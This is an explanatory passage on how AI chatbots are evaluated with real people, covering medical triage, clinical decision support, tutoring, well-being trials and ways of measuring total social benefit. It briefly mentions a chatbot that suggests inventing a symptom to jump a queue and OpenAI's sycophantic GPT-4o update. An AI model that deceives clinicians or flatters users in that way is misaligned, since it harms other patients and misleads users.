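For the first comparison, the researchers selected 236 multiple-choice questions that mentioned conditions relevant to the ten scenarios. The questions came from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The researchers compared each model's exam score on a scenario's topic with how well people using that model handled the scenario. Exam scores were higher than user scores in 56 of 60 comparisons, and mostly above the human pass mark of 60%. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam while fewer than 20% of its users answered correctly. Exam scores and user results were largely uncorrelated.

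The absence of a correlation is less conclusive than the size of the gap. Some topics had few exam questions (ten for subarachnoid haemorrhage and six for tinnitus), so their scores are imprecise. With only three models, the comparison mainly tests whether users do better on topics the models know well, and can't establish whether people would make better decisions with a model that scores higher overall.

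The other comparison replaced the participants with GPT-4o. The researchers told it to play a patient with no medical knowledge, gave it a scenario and had it consult each of the three models. They ran 300 of these conversations in total.

| | Models alone | Simulated patients | Real participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | 60.7% ± 5.5 | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right level of care | 56.3% | 57.3% ± 5.6 | under 44.2% |

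The simulation reproduced part of the loss of accuracy on diagnosis but none of the loss on level of care. It also did not reproduce the variation among people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients chose the right level of care either every time or never.

The simulation also did not reliably identify which scenarios people would find hard. With GPT-4o as the assistant, real people scored about 3 points higher for level of care (interval 1 to 6) on scenarios where simulated patients scored 10 points higher. The relationship was weaker for Command R+, and there was none for naming conditions with any of the models. The intervals are wide because each estimate is based on ten scenarios.

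### Simulated users in other research

Researchers now use models in place of people in many kinds of tests, including as the simulated customers in Liang and colleagues' experiments. Recent work suggests that simulations often overstate how well models perform with people, as Bean and colleagues' did. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. The simulated users were too cooperative and rarely showed realistic frustration or ambiguity, so the agents succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulated users also gave more favourable feedback than people did. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) compared simulated conversations with about 1,000 real ones from 16 kinds of chatbot use, and likewise warns that simulation may make chatbots look better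 than they are.

A simulator could still be useful if its errors were constant, because developers could then compare two versions of a chatbot even if both scores were too high. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, tested this idea on a simple decision from an earlier experiment by other researchers, in which people saw the beginning of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. People relied on the AI far more when it sounded certain, and somewhat more in mathematics than in law.

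Wang and Hu tried to reproduce the 15 published rates with simulators, and the best one was off by 22.5 percentage points on average. Its estimates of the differences between subjects were off by 8.3 points, while assuming that the subject made no difference would have been off by 4.6 points. Wang and Hu used open models with at most 72 billion parameters and the results of a single human study, so stronger simulators may do better. But a developer can't know that a simulator is accurate for a given task without testing some people on that task.

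### Written scenarios, older models and web search

Participants in the Oxford trial were not ill. Ethan Goh, who leads a research network on medical AI at Stanford, told the New York Times that people may talk to chatbots differently about their own health. Real patients might do better or worse than the participants did. They can feel where the pain is and have a stronger reason to get the decision right than someone paid £2.25, but they have no written summary to copy symptoms from and may be frightened. The trial recorded which service people said they needed, which is an indirect measure of what they would do and an even less direct measure of their health. Naming the right condition matters less than choosing the right service, since someone who goes to hospital for the wrong reason will still see a doctor.

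The chatbots were also two years old by October 2026. OpenAI's spokesperson, citing internal data, said that newer models were significantly better at health questions and made fewer mistakes in urgent situations. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models would probably score higher on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether their users would do better. According to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, Adam Mahdi, the trial's senior researcher, said the models were already so accurate that improving their medical knowledge would be difficult, and that the problem was their interaction with people. His argument is good for diagnosis, where the models alone scored about 95%, but weaker for level of care, where they were wrong nearly half the time and better models could help a lot.

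Newer products have not clearly solved that problem. *CARE-Bench* cites a 2026 study by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies. It also recommended too much care for 64.8% of problems that people could manage at home. The structured test used written cases, so the figures don't show what happens when people describe their own symptoms. Finding that out would require a new trial with current models.

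The trial also doesn't show that a chatbot is useless to someone with no other help, because the control group had help, mostly from web search. But search is the realistic alternative for most people in Britain, so the trial compares the options they actually have. Search engines now often show AI-written summaries above their results, which was uncommon in 2024, so the comparison would be harder to run today.

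A larger Chinese trial could test whether the findings hold elsewhere. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's registry entry, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, lists 6,360 participants. The researchers assigned them to use either an AI chatbot or ordinary internet search for written cases. The trial finished in July 2025, but it is unclear whether its results have been published.

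### Clinicians as users: the Penda Health trial

Someone with medical training should find it easier to give a model the relevant facts and judge its advice. Penda Health, which runs clinics in and around Nairobi, built AI Consult, a tool that uses GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes during a visit and alert them if something looks wrong. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), an observational study of about 40,000 visits, found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

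Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomised trial of whether patients got better, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinical officers, who treat patients in Kenya after a three-year diploma, to work with or without the tool. Randomising the officers meant that none had to switch between the two from one patient to the next. The officers saw 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025. Experts judged the main outcome, which was treatment failure within 14 days.

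Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not show a benefit. The adjustment reversed the raw difference, probably because the two groups' patients were distributed differently across clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group, while another had 90 and 585. If treatment failed more often at clinics where the AI group was larger, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it was.

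The officers' written work did improve. When experts reviewed 2,000 visits, the odds of an appropriate recorded diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the tool, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. Patients in both groups were equally satisfied, and antibiotic use and the diagnosis of high blood pressure did not clearly improve. A developer who measured only the quality of the notes would have reported a clear success.

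Treatment failure was rare in both groups, so the tool could not have reduced it much. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that its true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. A trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest changes in deaths or hospital admissions. An average effect this small could still include large benefits for a few people. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a clinical officer said the tool helped her catch an infant's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed.

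Even trained users often did not fully follow good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious alerts and rated 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the officer's decision about how far to follow the advice unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

### A chatbot that interviews the patient

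A trial in which the chatbot led the conversation had better results, although it measured different outcomes. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers randomly assigned 2,069 patients to use a chatbot called PreA, alone or with help from staff, or to go straight to their specialist appointment. PreA took the patient's history, made a preliminary diagnosis, suggested tests and wrote a report for the specialist. Patients who used it therefore didn't have to know which symptoms to mention or which possible diagnosis to choose, the two tasks on which the Oxford participants did badly.

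When patients used PreA alone, their consultations were 28.7% shorter, at 3.14 minutes instead of 4.41. Doctors' average rating of how well care was coordinated rose from 1.73 to 3.69, and patients found communication easier. Patients who used PreA alone did as well on these measures as those who had help. The time saved is useful in a crowded clinic, but a shorter consultation is better for the patient only if the doctor misses nothing important, which these measures can't establish.

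## Learning and well-being trials: effects after the conversation ends

In the Oxford trial, people made a medical decision right after talking to a chatbot. Learning and well-being can keep changing for weeks after a conversation, so researchers have to choose both what to measure and when. Their result supports a claim only about that outcome over that period. For example, a chatbot that raises a student's homework marks may lower their exam marks.

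### GPT-4 in mathematics lessons

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports a randomised trial of GPT-4 at a high school in Turkey. PNAS published the paper in 2025. The trial included nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Its four 90-minute sessions covered about 15% of the term's mathematics. In each session, students worked on practice problems and then took an exam on the same material without help.

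The groups differed only in how they practised. The control group had textbooks and notes. The "GPT Base" group had laptops with a program much like ChatGPT that the researchers had told only to act as a mathematics tutor. The "GPT Tutor" group used a version with safeguards. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* explains that this version used teachers' input and gave students hints instead of the answer.

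An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the results relative to the control group:

| Group | Practice, with the tool | Exam, without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | +48% | −17% |
| GPT Tutor | +127% | about the same |

These are percentages of the control group's score, not percentage points. If the control group had averaged 30 out of 100 on both tests, the GPT Base group would have scored about 44 in practice and 25 in the exam, and the GPT Tutor group about 68 and 30.

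Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used GPT Base as a "crutch". A student who asks for the solution finishes the problem without working out the method, and then has to do so for the first time in the exam. In a survey, students with GPT Base were unaware that they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done better in the exam.

The safeguards largely removed the harm but produced no benefit, even though practice scores more than doubled. The trial can't show which safeguard mattered, because GPT Tutor combined the teachers' input with the instruction to give hints.

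Students took the exam in the same session as the practice, so the trial doesn't show what they remembered at the end of the year. It also doesn't show that an unaided exam is the right outcome to measure. For a student who will always have the tool at work, the 48% gain may matter more than the 17% loss. Schools usually care about the unaided score because later topics build on earlier ones, and because someone who can't do the mathematics will have trouble spotting the tool's mistakes.

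### Guided use in a statistics course

If hints are less harmful than answers, teachers might get the same protection by training students to ask for hints. In *Beyond Access*, Amanlou, Amou-Jafari and colleagues (2026) tested this in a four-week summer course on probability and statistics at the University of Tehran. One group practised without AI, and another used GPT-4o mini freely. A third group used the same model after being trained to ask for explanations and step-by-step hints and to check the replies. Nobody had help in the weekly quizzes or the final exam, which came two weeks after the last quiz.

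The table shows average scores out of 100 for the last topic and the final exam.

| Test | No AI | Unrestricted AI | Guided AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice assignment | 51.5 | 66.0 | 51.8 |
| Quiz without help | 50.1 | 56.8 | 73.3 |
| Final exam without help | 56.0 | 56.2 | 70.4 |

Students with unrestricted AI scored highest in practice, but the guided students did best once everyone worked alone. This resembles the pattern in Turkey, except that students with unrestricted AI did no worse than those with no AI. The study was too small to rule out such harm. The analysis covers 37 of the 57 students who enrolled, about a dozen per group. The guided group's 14-point lead over the no-AI group on the final exam has a 95% confidence interval from −3 to 31.

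Amanlou and colleagues also did not assign students to groups at random. They first divided the students by hand so that each group had a similar mix of early scores. Then, before looking at the outcome scores, they read the chat transcripts and moved four students according to how they had actually used the model. If a diligent student in the unrestricted group asked for hints on her own initiative, the analysis would count her good exam mark in favour of guided use, although she might have done just as well without AI. The researchers therefore describe the differences as associations and call for larger randomised studies.

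The training seemed to change how students used the model. Under the original grouping, trained students followed an average of 3.2 of the six rules for good use, compared with 2.4 for the others. Whether the training improved their learning is much less certain.

### Personal advice and well-being

Exams can test learning, but researchers who study well-being mostly have to ask people how they feel. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that used this method, run for the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In July 2025, 2,302 British adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while about one in nine, chosen at random, discussed a hobby or interest. Two to three weeks later, about 95% answered a second set of questions.

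Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The chatbot had also made suggestions to the hobby group, and 59.5% of that group said they had followed them. People were not more cautious when the stakes were higher. More than 60% of participants followed advice that a model grading the transcripts had rated as high-stakes.

Luettgau and colleagues measured well-being by combining ten questionnaires on subjects such as mood, sleep and anxiety into one score. Right after the conversation, the people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group, with an interval from 0.15 to 0.03 lower. By the follow-up, they scored 0.02 lower, with an interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher.

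When Luettgau and colleagues write in their abstract that personal advice temporarily "reduced" well-being, they are comparing people who received it with people who had just spent 20 minutes on something they enjoy. In their discussion, they describe both kinds of conversation as giving a temporary boost, so the advice may have given a smaller boost rather than lowering well-being.

Participants who followed the advice reported more improvement than those who did not, but people in the hobby group who followed suggestions improved at least as much. This is probably because someone who is ready to change something in their life will both take advice and feel better some weeks later, whatever the advice was.

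A developer who judged the advice by how often people acted on it would have seen a large success, since the rate was 16 percentage points higher than in the hobby group, but there was no lasting gain in well-being. Asking people later whether the advice had made them feel better would have been less misleading, because the two groups gave similar answers when the researchers asked this at follow-up.

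Everyone in the trial talked to GPT-4o, so the results can't be used to judge whether that is better than talking to nobody. They are also weak evidence about people in crisis, who were not studied. A second model checked each reply and blocked any that seemed harmful. Without this filter, about 1% of participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful reply. Roughly 6% to 8% of participants scored noticeably worse on short depression and anxiety questionnaires by the follow-up, but the rate was similar whatever they had talked about.

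### Loneliness and heavy use of ChatGPT

One 20-minute conversation is also a poor test of what daily use does. OpenAI's *Affective Use Study* describes a preregistered four-week trial in which the MIT Media Lab followed nearly 1,000 people using ChatGPT. The researchers asked participants about loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, such as finding it hard to stop.

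The study randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. People assigned to personal topics became slightly lonelier than those who could choose freely, but tended to depend on the chatbot less. Voice at first appeared to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text.

The finding that drew most attention was that people who used ChatGPT more each day tended to be lonelier, to depend on it more and to spend less time with others. Participants chose how much to use it, so this correlation could mean that heavy use makes people lonely, that lonely people use chatbots more, or that something else, such as losing a job, causes both. Cathy Mengying Fang, one of the researchers, warns in MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness* against concluding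 that more use necessarily does harm.

The finding that voice's advantages shrank among heavy users has the same problem. Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so heavy users of voice and heavy users of text may be different kinds of people. To test the effect of heavy use, researchers would need to assign the amount of use randomly, for example by limiting a random half of the participants to ten minutes a day.

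OpenAI had treated frequent return visits as a good sign when it tested its sycophantic GPT-4o update. In this trial, heavier use was associated with worse outcomes. Even if ChatGPT caused none of the loneliness, rising use would not be reliable evidence that users were doing well.

### Six weeks with the Flourish app

A chatbot built to improve well-being may do better than a general one. Flourish is a phone app in which a chatbot called Sunnie asks how users feel and suggests activities such as journaling or complimenting a friend. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, tested it on 486 undergraduates at three American institutions in autumn 2024. They randomly assigned half the students to receive the app for six weeks and the rest to a waiting list. They asked those with the app to use it at least two days a week.

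By the end, students with the app reported more positive feelings than the control group, by 0.33 standard deviations. If feelings follow a bell curve, the average student with the app felt better than about 63% of the control group. Loneliness fell in both groups but more steeply with the app, and belonging and resilience improved. Mindfulness and a general measure of flourishing held steady with the app but declined in the control group.

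The app had no significant effect on negative feelings, depression, anxiety or stress. Cachia and colleagues suggest this is because the students were not ill to begin with and the app is meant to build strengths. That is plausible, but the trial then supports a claim about feeling good and connected, not one about preventing mental illness.

The evidence for the benefits is also fairly weak. The six measures that changed significantly had p-values from 0.020 to 0.047, just under the usual limit of 0.05. (A p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if the app made no difference.) The team tested eight main measures, and none would remain significant after a strict correction for testing that many. The abstract also lists closeness to the community among the significant gains, although its p-value was 0.07. However, the gains are all in the same direction, and the team registered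 its hypotheses and published its data.

Two of the six researchers are employees and directors of the company that makes Flourish, and a third advises it and owns shares. The other three, who declare no conflicts, led recruitment and data collection. This reduces the risk of bias in gathering data, but people with a stake in the result still helped choose which outcomes to measure and write up the findings. A replication by an independent team would be stronger evidence.

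Engagement did not closely track the benefit. The share of students who opened the app fell from 96% in the first two weeks to 76% in the last two, while the gap in positive feelings grew. When asked what using the app had been like, 58% of those who answered volunteered that it had improved their well-being. Those answers would have been a poor guide to the app's effect on anxiety or depression.

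### Why these results can mislead

All three well-being trials rely on what participants say about themselves. People who know they have received a new app may report an improvement because they expect to feel better or want to please the researchers, reasons that don't apply to students on a waiting list. Luettgau and colleagues also relied on participants to report whether they had followed the advice. Researchers could check some of these reports by asking for evidence of a job application, or by asking friends how often they had seen the participant.

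Missing answers can create an effect even when equal numbers drop out of each group. Suppose an app does nothing, and in each group of 100 people half score 40 for well-being and half score 60. Thirty people leave each group before the last survey. In the control group, 15 low scorers and 15 high scorers leave, so the average stays at 50. In the app group, the low scorers find the app irritating, and 25 of the 30 who leave are low scorers. The average among those who remain is then

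(25 × 40 + 45 × 60) / 70 ≈ 52.9

In the Flourish trial, the app appears to have raised well-being by almost three points. The last survey was completed by 74% of the app group and 70% of the control group. These similar rates are reassuring but can't exclude bias from dropout. The risk is much lower in the trial of personal advice, where only about 5% of participants were missing.

The trials also used different kinds of control group. Suppose any friendly 20-minute chat raises people's mood by three points. A chatbot that gives advice would then show a three-point benefit over a waiting list, but none over a chatbot that talks about hobbies. So the positive result for Flourish and the neutral one for personal advice could come from chatbots that help about equally. A waiting list is the right comparison for a university deciding whether to offer an app at all. To find out whether the app's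 psychological content adds anything, the university would need to give the control group another pleasant app.

None of the three trials followed people for longer than six weeks, so they could not have detected a dependence that builds up over a year or a benefit from a changed career. Following people for a year costs more, loses more participants and makes it more likely that the model will change before the results appear.

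Even in short trials, the model tested can be outdated by the time the results are published. The students in Turkey used GPT-4 in 2023, almost two years before PNAS published the results. Luettgau and colleagues finished collecting data around the end of July 2025, and GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT by the time their paper came out. A newer model may give better advice or refuse to do a student's homework, so its effects may differ in size from those measured in the trial.

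The cause of an effect may persist after the tested model is replaced. If students learn less because they skip the work of finding a method, a more accurate chatbot would not fix the problem and could make it worse. Some evidence suggests that the model version matters little for learning. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* (2026), which combines many earlier studies, found no significant difference in results between ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4, or between shorter and longer programmes. But those studies differ in many other ways, which could hide a real difference.

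### A tool that helps in week one and harms in week twelve

An invented example shows how much a trial's result can depend on when students are tested. Two groups of students start a statistics course with an average score of 50 on tests taken without help. The control group solves problems alone and gains two points a week. The other group uses a chatbot, which clears up some basic misunderstandings in the first session and immediately raises their average by five points. After that, the students let it do half of each problem, so they gain only one point a week from practice.

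After t weeks, the control group scores 50 + 2t and the chatbot group scores 55 + t. The effect of the chatbot is the difference, 5 − t.

| Week | Control group | Chatbot group | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 56 | +4 |
| 5 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 12 | 74 | 67 | −7 |

A team running this trial could correctly report a benefit, no effect or harm, depending on the week in which it tested the students. The students might well be satisfied throughout, because their scores rise every week. A school that compared only its chatbot users' scores before and after the course would find a gain of 17 points and might buy more licences.

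The chatbot is a good choice for a student with an exam in week three. For a student with an exam in week twelve, the best option is to use it in week one and then work alone. That student would have 56 points after the first week and gain two points in each of the next eleven, finishing on 78. A trial that compared only using the chatbot all term with never using it would miss this option.

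## Can benefit to humanity as a whole be measured?

The learning and well-being trials measured effects on participants, but chatbot use can also help or harm other people. In the headache example, a chatbot that suggests inventing a symptom may get its user treated sooner while a sicker patient waits longer, and a trial that followed only the user would count this as a success.

### Direct and social alignment

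*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of alignment. A system is directly aligned if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of its effects on others. It is socially aligned if its goals are consistent with those of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. The difference lies in externalities, effects on people who neither agreed to them nor were compensated for them.

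In one of their examples, Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network, but the system also increases political polarisation. If this dismays him, the system fails at direct alignment because he gave it too narrow a goal. If he doesn't mind, it is directly aligned but not socially aligned.

Externalities can also be good. A tool that speeds up scientific discovery may benefit society far more than it benefits its developer. Social alignment therefore doesn't require a system to have no bad effects on anyone. Korinek and Balwit accept that a system which creates a lot of value but displaces some jobs may be worth having, if society would choose that balance. A single figure for the balance would depend on four choices:

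| Choice | What depends on it |
|---|---|
| Whose lives count | Whether to include people who never use AI, people abroad and people not yet born |
| What is good for them | Whether to count money, health, satisfaction with life or something else |
| How to add up gains and losses | Whether a large gain for one person can outweigh a loss for another |
| What to compare with | Whether the alternative is no AI, slower progress in AI or simply last year |

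### Three people and two policies

Suppose a society has three people, each with a well-being of 10. An uneven policy would change their levels to 40, 10 and 4, while an even policy would raise all three to 13. A social welfare function is a rule that scores each outcome so that society can choose the one with the highest score.

Classical utilitarians add up everyone's well-being. Under the maximin rule, associated with the philosopher John Rawls, only the worst-off person's well-being counts. A third rule multiplies people's well-being scores together, which gives a low result if anyone's score is very low. The table shows which policy each rule favours.

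| Figures | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| As given | Uneven (54 to 39) | Even (2,197 to 1,600) | Even (13 to 4) |
| With 10 added to every figure | Uneven (84 to 69) | Uneven (14,000 to 12,167) | Even (23 to 14) |
| With the first person's figures divided by 10 | Even (27.3 to 18) | Even (219.7 to 160) | Uneven (4 to 1.3) |

In the first row, the rules give different results because they treat the first person's gain of 30 and the third person's loss of 6 differently. The other rows change only the scale. Adding 10 to every figure moves the zero point and reverses the product's result. Dividing one person's figures by 10, which might correspond to that person describing the same life in more modest terms, reverses the results of both the sum and the minimum.

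A rule therefore makes sense only if the figures contain the information it uses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains that the sum requires comparing the sizes of different people's gains and losses, while maximin requires comparing how well off they are. Prioritarian rules, which give extra weight to gains for the badly off, also need a meaningful zero. They raise each person's well-being to a power r between 0 and 1 before adding. With r = 0.5, the uneven policy still scores higher, by 11.5 to 10.8. The even policy scores higher only if r is below about 0.23, so people who agree on giving priority to the badly off can still disagree about which policy is better.

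### Arrow's theorem

One way to avoid comparing people's well-being is to use only the order in which each person ranks the options, as many voting systems do. Suppose three people rank three uses of public money:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Hospitals | Schools | Tax cuts |
| Ben | Schools | Tax cuts | Hospitals |
| Cat | Tax cuts | Hospitals | Schools |

If two of three voters prefer hospitals to schools, two prefer schools to tax cuts, and two prefer tax cuts to hospitals, majority voting produces a cycle with no best option. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

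In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem is not confined to majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) states his conditions for a rule that turns individual rankings into a ranking for society:

- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- **Social ordering:** the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
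- **Weak Pareto:** if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, society's ranking does too.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is nobody whose strict preferences society's ranking always follows.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** how society ranks two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.

Arrow's theorem is that no rule meets all five conditions when there are more than two options. Majority voting fails social ordering. The Borda count, which gives each option points for its place in each person's ranking, fails independence. In a 15-voter example in the encyclopedia's entry on social choice, option z beats option x by 52 points to 51. When one voter moves two other options in their ranking but still prefers x to z, x wins by 52 to 51.

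The theorem covers only rules that use rankings alone. Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's, so he gave his rules no information about how strongly people prefer an option. Rankings therefore can't show that one person would gain 30 from the uneven policy while another would lose 6. A rule that can also use comparisons of either people's gains or their levels of well-being can meet all five conditions, as the sum and maximin both do. Arrow's theorem therefore doesn't rule out a measure of total benefit, but it shows that rankings are not enough to build one.

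### Harsanyi's theorem

John Harsanyi, another economist, started from people's choices between lotteries, which carry more information than rankings. If someone is indifferent between getting their second choice for certain and a lottery with a 70% chance of their first choice and a 30% chance of their last, we can give the second choice a utility of 0.7, on a scale where the last choice is 0 and the first is 1.

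Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, set out the theorem, which Harsanyi published in 1955. It assumes that both individuals and society rank lotteries by expected utility, the average of the possible utilities weighted by their chances. It also assumes that society prefers one lottery to another if somebody prefers it and everybody finds it at least as good. Finally, for each person there must be some pair of lotteries that matters to that person and nobody else. Society's utility for any lottery p must then have the form

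V(p) = w₁v₁(p) + w₂v₂(p) + … + wₙvₙ(p) + c

where v₁ to vₙ are the individuals' utilities, the weights w₁ to wₙ are all positive, and c is a constant.

The theorem gives a weighted sum without assuming that utilities are comparable between people, but it doesn't determine the weights. If we divide one person's utilities by 10, that person's weight becomes ten times as large and society's choices stay the same. Comparability gives the sum a meaning. If the utilities measure well-being and a unit is worth the same to everyone, we can require equal weights, which makes the sum the utilitarian total.

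Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that preferences between lotteries don't establish this. Other utility scales represent the same preferences equally well, and on some of them society's ranking is no longer a weighted sum.

Karni and Weymark respond with an openly moral assumption. They set each person's worst option to 0 and best option to 1, and treat opposing preferences of equal strength as cancelling out. Suppose the figures in the three-person example are utilities, and society can also leave things as they are. After rescaling, the uneven policy scores 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 and the even policy scores 0.1 + 1 + 1 = 2.1, whereas the original sum favoured the uneven policy. The method treats everyone as having the same capacity for well-being, even if they do not, so its comparison between people rests on a moral judgement that others may reject.

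### Why results from user trials do not add up

Even if everyone agreed on a rule, multiplying a trial's average effect by the number of users could give a badly wrong total. Suppose 100 people apply for 20 jobs, and a new AI tool makes an applicant 1.5 times as likely to be hired as one without it.

| Who has the tool | Chance with the tool | Chance without it | Average chance |
|---|---|---|---|
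| Nobody | – | 20% | 20% |
| One applicant | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| Half of them | 24% | 16% | 20% |
| Everyone | 20% | – | 20% |

A randomised trial that gave the tool to half the applicants would find a benefit of 8 percentage points. The tool creates no extra jobs, although multiplying this benefit by 100 applicants suggests eight. The control group doesn't show what would happen without the tool, because other applicants' use of it has reduced the control group's chances from 20% to 16%.

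This is an example of interference, which occurs when one participant's outcome depends on what other participants receive. Y₀, the outcome a person would have without the system, then has no single value. An applicant's chance without the tool is 20% if nobody else has it, but about 13% if everyone else does. All 100 applicants might therefore pay for a tool that helps none of them on average, because anyone who gave it up alone would have a lower chance.

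The example assumes a fixed number of jobs. If the tool helped employers find suitable people and expand, the average chance of being hired could rise. Interference also occurs without direct competition, as when programmers' extra code doubled their reviewers' workload.

Researchers can reduce the problem by randomising whole groups, for example by giving the tool to every applicant in some towns and to nobody in others. The comparison then includes people who lose out to users, as long as they look for work in their own town. This method works less well for effects that spread between groups, such as a scientific discovery or a change in national politics. A study of humanity as a whole would have no control group, because there is no separate society without AI.

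### Consumer surplus and GDP-B

Economists have estimated part of AI's benefit in money as consumer surplus, the difference between the most someone would pay for a product and what they actually pay. GDP, the market value of everything a country produces, misses most of this benefit when a product is free. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* also points out that disasters can raise GDP, because people spend money on repairs. The lab's alternative is GDP-B (the B stands for benefits).

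In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools such as ChatGPT for one month in return for a payment. Each user saw one of seven amounts between $1 and $500, chosen at random. They used the answers to estimate the share of users who would keep access at each price. The median value is the price at which half would give it up. The mean is the area under the curve of these shares, up to $500.

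| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median value per user per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Mean value per user per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| US users aged 18 to 64 | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116.2 billion | $172.3 billion |

The last row is the mean value times the number of users times 12. The lab's latest estimate, for July 2026, is $183 billion, although the average value per user had fallen slightly since March. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes an earlier estimate by Collis and Brynjolfsson of about $97 billion for 2024. Consumers worldwide spent an estimated $14.2 billion on these tools in 2025, so the tools seem to be worth much more to users than they pay for them.

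The total depends heavily on the roughly 12% of users who refused even $500. The calculation counts them at $500 each, which accounts for about $60 of the mean, or nearly half. If they would have needed $1,000, the total for March would be about $255 billion. But some people may refuse any offer in a survey without thinking about the amount, especially when they won't have to give anything up. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge this risk of hypothetical bias, and argue that it should affect changes over time less than the level.

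The survey also measures what people believe they would lose, which may differ from what they gain. The experienced programmers in METR's first trial thought AI had saved them time, but it had slowed them down. Someone who has become dependent on a chatbot might ask for more money to give it up, and the survey would count this as extra benefit.

Interference adds another difficulty, because the question is about one person giving up AI while others keep it. Each job applicant in the example would want payment to give up the tool under that condition. Those payments would add up to a large surplus even though the tool had not increased the number of people hired.

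Consumer surplus adds up benefits in money, so a dollar counts equally whoever receives it. Korinek and Balwit note that maximising a plain sum of consumption means maximising economic efficiency without regard to distribution. Income was only weakly related to how much people valued AI in this survey, but the total still doesn't show who gained. It also leaves out companies' profits, harm to people who don't use AI, and changes in expertise or the pace of science. Brynjolfsson, Collis and their co-authors list most of these omissions and say their study is not a full analysis of welfare.

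### Well-being-adjusted life years

Another approach measures benefit by people's ratings of their own lives instead of money. A well-being-adjusted life year, or WELLBY, is a gain of one point on a 0-to-10 scale of life satisfaction for one person for one year. Researchers can collect these ratings from both users and non-users, and a point counts equally for rich and poor people.

WELLBYs make very different effects comparable. Suppose a chatbot raises the life satisfaction of 100 million users by 0.02 points for a year, while the life satisfaction of a million people who lose work because of it falls by two points over the same year. The gain and the loss are both two million WELLBYs, so the net effect is zero. Someone who gives priority to the badly off would object to weighing them equally.

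Such a small gain would also be hard to measure. If ratings have a standard deviation of two points, a trial would need more than 300,000 people for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.02 points. The trials of chatbots and well-being had a few thousand participants at most. An effect too small for those trials to detect could therefore make the total positive or negative.

WELLBYs also depend on how people use the scale. One person's move from 6 to 7 may not be worth the same as another's, which is the problem of comparable units again. Counting deaths requires deciding which rating is equivalent to being dead. When someone who rates their life at 7 dies ten years early, the loss is 70 WELLBYs if a rating of 0 is equivalent to being dead, but 50 if a rating of 2 is.

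### The "Canaries" data on young workers

Employment data can show harm that a survey of AI users would miss. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the American payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month up to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by how many of each occupation's tasks language models could affect.

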